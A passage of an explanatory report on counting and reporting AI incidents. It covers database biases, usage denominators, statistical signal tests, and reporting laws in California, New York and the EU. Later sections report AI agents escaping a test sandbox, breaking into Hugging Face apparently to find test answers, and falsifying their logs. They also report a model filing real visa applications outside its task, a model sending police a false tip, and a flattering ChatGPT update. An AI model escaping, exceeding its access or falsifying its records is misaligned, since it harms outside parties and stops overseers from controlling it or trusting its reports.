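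It is also harder to identify the product involved. For 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues classed as malicious use, such as fraud or deepfakes, the records listed no company that had provided or deployed the system. Other incidents involve several companies. One entry covers a study of speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, all of which made more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers (on average, about 35 wrong words in every 100, compared with 19). An analyst could count this as one incident, five faulty products or a harm to every Black user.

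Even a product's name may not identify what caused the harm. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing antisemitic messages shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters, according to Stanford HAI. Reports about "Grok" from before and after that update concern systems that behaved differently. An analyst cannot tell which system a report concerns unless it records the version and settings.

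Researchers also don't agree on a list of harms. Allmendinger and colleagues use 24 types of risk, while a tracker at MIT uses 13 categories of harm. Without a shared list, disproportionality analysis would be much less reliable for AI incidents than it is for FAERS, especially since there are only a few thousand incidents and they often lack a product name.

### How a count can rise while the risk falls

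Suppose the number of people using AI systems grows from 100 million to 400 million from one year to the next, and the number of harms grows from 1,000 to 2,000. Journalists cover 5 percent of the harms in the first year and 10 percent in the second, and every harm they cover enters a database.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 400 million | × 4 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 2,000 | × 2 |
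| Harms per million users | 10 | 5 | × 0.5 |
| Share of harms in the press | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 200 | × 4 |

The database shows four times as many incidents, although the risk to each user has halved. The count depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = users × harms per user × share of harms recorded

Dividing by the number of users would not be enough to correct the error. Both years have 0.5 recorded incidents per million users, so the risk would seem unchanged. An analyst also needs to know that press coverage doubled.

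The database could contain the same records even if the danger were growing. If there were 8,000 harms in the second year and journalists covered only 2.5 percent of them, the database would again have 200 incidents. With the same number of users as before, the risk to each would have doubled.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to calculate a ratio of incidents to use, like road deaths per mile driven. They combined AIID incidents with lawsuits and company disclosures such as account bans, and compared them with an index of users, messages, computation and spending. From 2023 to 2025, their incident index grew 3.8-fold and their usage index 19-fold, so the ratio fell by about 80 percent. It also fell in 44 of the 45 variations that left out one or two data sources.

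That consistency makes it less likely that one unusual source produced the result, but it does not show how much of the fall reflects safer systems. If the true risk per use had stayed the same, the share of harms recorded would have had to fall by about 80 percent to produce the same ratio. Such a large drop would be surprising, but Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the AIID is growing as AI becomes routine, so some of the apparent improvement is probably due to missing data. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and has a commercial interest in showing that they are insurable.

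### Published trends and their warnings

Stanford HAI lists the AIID's rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025 among the highlights of its chapter on responsible AI. It cites the figures to support its claim that safety benchmarking has not kept up with AI's advances and deployment. It is careful to call the incidents "documented" or "reported," and it warns that the AIID favors English-language media and highly visible events.

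However, the discussion of incidents does not compare the counts with the growth in use. The number of recorded incidents rose 55 percent from 2024 to 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 300 million to 850 million during 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. Many AIID incidents have nothing to do with ChatGPT, so these numbers do not give a rate, but they show that more use could easily account for the increase without AI systems becoming more dangerous.

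Stanford HAI also observes that both databases show a sharp rise. This is weaker evidence that incidents are increasing than it seems, because more press interest in AI would raise both counts. The OECD says on the monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but more articles about new products or share prices would also lower that share, so the fall doesn't show that AI has become safer.

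OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Growth in the total number of reports does not distort these shares, so they are useful for seeing where attention is moving. But the share for privacy harms could fall only because coverage of deepfakes grew, much as reports about one drug can mask a signal for another.

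MIT's AI Incident Tracker displays charts based on the AIID. A language model reads the reports and rates each incident's severity in 13 categories, including physical injury, financial loss and psychological harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which explains these ratings, warns that reporting is voluntary, that the sample is biased and that the model's ratings sometimes differ from experts'. One incident can count in several categories, and the scale does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs. Trends are best treated as "indicative" and checked by other means. Better classification would reduce rating errors but would not add unreported incidents.

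### Estimates based on a known number of users

An AI company can count its users and may be able to search their conversations for signs of harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", as Mengesha and colleagues report. With 850 million weekly users, that would be about 1.3 million people a week. No one could have inferred a number this large from individual cases in the incident databases, because almost none of these conversations become news.

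The estimate has a denominator, but it does not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have had suicidal thoughts anyway, and some may have received useful help. OpenAI also chose the definition and made the measurement itself. The company acknowledges that small changes in method can greatly affect estimates of such rare events. If its detection wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users who had no such conversation, those errors would make up two-thirds of the 0.15 percent.

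A company's data can also reflect how hard it looks for problems. Trout and colleagues compared a combined measure of OpenAI's content moderation and reports of harmful content with the number of daily ChatGPT messages. From 2024 to 2025, the combined measure grew 5.1-fold and daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell only slightly. The actual improvement may have been larger, because OpenAI may have detected violations it would previously have missed.

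Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate that people in the United States had about 4 million chatbot conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the number of these conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while the share fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent. Over the same period, matching incidents in the AIID increased from two to 12.

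This real case resembles the invented example, but the estimates depend on some bold assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues applied the 0.15 percent to every major chatbot and to both years, so the tripling in conversations reflects only growth in the number of users. The rates of poor responses come from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations and probably overstate how often chatbots respond badly in ordinary ones. The estimates also do not separate teenagers from adults, although most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers. Allowing for rough margins of error, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59 percent probability that risk per conversation had fallen while use grew and a 10 percent probability that both had risen. They otherwise considered the trend too uncertain to classify.

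## Proposals and laws for reporting AI incidents

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor usually record a harm only after a journalist has written about it. Researchers have proposed systems that would collect reports directly from developers and users, as FAERS does from manufacturers and patients. Several governments now require developers to report some incidents.

### The Stanford proposal

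*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a government-run system with two tiers. AI developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures. Users, and businesses that build on the models, could report less serious harms voluntarily.

Developers know the most about how their models fail, but reporting a failure can expose them to lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. The proposal would therefore protect companies from punitive enforcement if they reported promptly and openly, unless they were guilty of willful negligence or misconduct.

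Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of US reporting systems to decide which features mattered, then looked for them in 11 systems. Four of the 11, including FAERS and VAERS, combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, although the government was still setting up the one for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four protect at least some reporters from civil lawsuits. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the Federal Aviation Administration, goes furthest by also shielding people who file reports from penalties such as the suspension of a flying certificate.

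The survey shows that governments can run mixed systems in technically complex industries. It compares the rules of the 11 systems but not their results, so it cannot show that mixed systems detect more harms than the others. One of the 11, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, does not depend on reports.

The mandatory list would start out narrow because, as Gailmard and colleagues warn, broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with low-priority reports. VAERS instead accepts every report, so that it can receive reports of harms nobody suspects. A short list of severe events mostly contains dangers that someone has already thought of, so the Stanford design would depend largely on voluntary reports to discover unexpected harms. Many people who could file a voluntary report never do.

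Gailmard and colleagues also concede that reports cannot show how large a risk is without base rates, such as how widely a model is used or how often people enter a certain type of prompt. They do not solve this problem, although developers have many of these figures and a mandatory system could collect them.

### The Berkeley method

Analysts can learn more from reports about a system if they know who uses it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a group of users is overrepresented among the reports about one system. The group might be young men who received a vaccine, or Black applicants to a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans.

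The relative risk of a group G is the rate of harm in that group divided by the average rate:

relative risk = P(harm | G) ÷ P(harm)

The reports reveal harm only indirectly, so the method also uses the ratio of reports to harms. Call this ratio ρ for all users and ρ_G for the group:

ρ = P(report) ÷ P(harm)

ρ_G = P(report | G) ÷ P(harm | G)

Solving these for the two rates of harm and dividing one by the other gives:

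relative risk = [P(report | G) ÷ P(report)] × (ρ ÷ ρ_G)

By Bayes' rule, the part in square brackets equals the group's share of reports divided by its share of users. Suppose this is at least β. Suppose also that the group's ratio of reports to harms is at most b times the average, so that ρ ÷ ρ_G is at least 1/b. Then:

relative risk ≥ β / b

If a group makes up 20 percent of users and 35 percent of reports, β is 35/20 = 1.75. If its members file at most 25 percent more reports per harm than average, b is 1.25. The relative risk is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so members of the group experience harm at least 40 percent more often than the average user.

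As with the PRR, uniform underreporting does not change this result, but publicity that reaches one group more than others does, because it raises that group's ρ_G. If b could be as high as 1.75, the bound in the example would fall to 1, and the analyst could conclude nothing about the group's risk from the reports. Because b cannot be determined from the reports alone, the analyst has to assume a value or find outside evidence.

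An agency would want to repeat the test after every new report, but each repetition is another chance for a false alarm. One of the algorithms that Dai and colleagues tried limits this risk by treating the reports as a series of bets. Each group has an imaginary stake, which grows when a report comes from that group and shrinks when a report comes from another. With 29 groups and a 10 percent limit on the overall chance of a false alarm, the algorithm flags a group when its stake has grown 290-fold. A group that is not overrepresented by the chosen factor has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever being flagged, so the chance of any false alarm across all 29 groups is at most 10 percent.

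Dai and colleagues tested the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, taking the reports in the order they arrived. They set β at 2, so the algorithms looked for groups whose share of reports was more than twice their share of vaccinated people.

| Algorithm | Men aged 18–29 flagged | Boys aged 12–17 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Z-test | after 34 reports (February 22, 2021) | after 256 reports (May 10) |
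| Betting | after 61 reports (March 23) | after 241 reports (May 8) |
| Strict Z-test | after 69 reports (March 28) | after 530 reports (May 30) |

The approximate test raised an alarm soonest, but its limit on false alarms is reliable only when there are many reports. All three algorithms flagged the younger group later, partly because regulators did not authorize vaccination for ages 12 to 15 until May.

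This was a favorable test case. The CDC had data on who had received the vaccine, though not for age and sex together, so Dai and colleagues estimated each group's size by multiplying its age share by its sex share. They also chose myocarditis in advance, knowing that doctors had begun to describe cases in early 2021. An agency that searched for every possible illness would need more evidence before raising an alarm. The test also does not show that the vaccine caused the illness, because it compares vaccinated people with one another, and a group that is prone to myocarditis anyway would also stand out.

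Dai and colleagues then simulated complaints from people whom three large lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019. They looked for groups whose members were refused unusually often despite healthy finances. At β = 1.2, the betting algorithm needed about 400 to 640 reports on average to flag a group, depending on who was most likely to complain. The groups it flagged first had a true relative risk of about 1.7. At β = 1.8, it needed roughly 4,600 to 16,400 reports. The approximate test was less reliable. When people with poor finances complained most, it flagged groups at β = 1.6 whose true risk averaged only 5 percent above normal.

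### Reporting laws in California, New York and the EU

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a public safety authority within 24 hours.

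Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes three types of incident that qualify under California's law. The first is theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or unauthorized access or changes to them, if this leads to death or injury. The second is a loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, and the third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the law also covers some dangerously deceptive behavior by models.

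Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same confidential portal as developers. According to the statute's text on the legal reference site Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. This channel is much narrower than VAERS. Someone who lost money because of a chatbot's bad advice could not easily explain why the loss qualifies. Reports also need not include the model's version or its number of users, the denominator needed to calculate an incident rate.

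The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state is due to begin publishing annual summaries on January 1, 2027, so no official count is available yet. Johnson (2025) reported for the news site CalMatters that the summaries will not name the models involved. Outside researchers therefore could not use them for the disproportionality analyses they run on FAERS.

Even a count of zero reports under SB 53 would be hard to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but says California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

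New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that require incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act covers models based on the money and computing power needed to train them, and it creates an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. The 2025 version of the bill gave developers 72 hours to report. Its reporting threshold was lower than California's, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (September 2025). An event could qualify if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if the harm had not occurred.

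The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice gives developers between two and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm.

### The Hugging Face breach

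In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had confined them to an isolated computer system and switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

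A California official told a legislative hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. The breach caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs, but the law's rule on deceptive behavior applies only outside an evaluation, according to Mission Local.

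California's emergency office defended SB 53 by saying that it was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That would be a good answer if an outsider had hacked OpenAI, but the attackers were OpenAI's own models, and a law about losing control of AI could reasonably be expected to cover them. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

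The public learned what had happened because the two companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to an 18-day period that began in late June. It had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked.

### Near misses and weak reports

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, uses the breach to argue for broader laws. It recommends that developers report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases, and developers would have to preserve the necessary data, plan how to fix the failures and share the lessons with other companies. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the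 breach, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly argued in 2024 that an independent agency should investigate AI incidents. Investigators could examine AI incident reports as clinicians examine the reports behind a high ratio in FAERS, and they could also demand evidence that the original report left out.

Whether an event is a near miss depends on the harm in question. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion, but the breach was a near miss with respect to the deaths and catastrophes that SB 53 covers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harms and near misses as incidents, but notes that the term "AI incident" had no agreed definition as of July 2025.

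The worry about a flood of weak reports is strongest for near misses. An agent under test may try many forbidden actions in a day, and if developers had to report every blocked attempt, the important ones could be hard to find. But a near-miss rule can be narrow. One of the 11 systems in the Stanford survey requires pilots and air traffic controllers to report near midair collisions, a specific, serious event that need not hurt anyone. A law could similarly require a report whenever an AI agent gains unauthorized access to another organization's computers. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach without covering every failed attempt.

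### The White House process and the cost of candor

The federal government began to create its own disclosure process in October 2026. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process.

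The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises the limits or safeguards that its operator set. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if a hostile person directed the agent. The agencies also want reports of near misses.

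This definition would probably include the Hugging Face breach. It may also include an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there over the course of the tests. The department processed none of them. The episode caused no injury to report under SB 53, but it revealed a weakness that could have worse consequences on another website.

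Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a rule like that would not have penalized the company for taking two months to notice. A short deadline is of limited use unless developers also monitor their models well.

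Hoefer notes that a candid report may describe what failed and what engineers knew at the time. This could help other companies prevent a similar failure, but also help someone who wants to sue. GovAI therefore suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and honestly. California relies on confidentiality, which may encourage candor but prevents the public from seeing which models cause problems. Under FAERS, by contrast, drug manufacturers must report, and the public can look up reports by drug name.

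### Reports from beyond the frontier companies

Laws that apply only to the largest developers will miss many harms, even if every developer complies. Matias and Zhang note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that developers often cannot observe what happens with open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The cost of training a model is also a poor guide to the danger of an agent built with it. Matias and Zhang would consider how independently the agent acts, which tools it can use and where people deploy it. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

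Matias and Zhang want incident reports from every company involved in supplying or deploying AI, and they want reporting to be less burdensome. They warn that New York's law gives some companies a reason not to report. That is another reason independent reports would be useful, since a customer or an affected bystander has less to lose by reporting than the developer does.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had missed the problem, but users complained about it online, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) observe that this problem was easy to turn into a popular post. A failure that affected only a few users, or was dull to read about, might have gone unnoticed.

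They propose public reporting channels that each cover one AI system, and they know of none in mainstream use. A government, a charity, the developer or a customer could run such a channel. For example, a hospital could collect doctors' reports about software that writes up their appointments. The hospital would also know which staff use the software, which the Berkeley test requires.

Someone would have to analyze the reports together, not just collect them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes consumers' complaints about banks and forwards each one to the company, which must respond. Academic researchers have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the database. They attribute this to its focus on resolving complaints one at a time, whereas CDC and FDA staff analyze VAERS reports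 together to look for signals.
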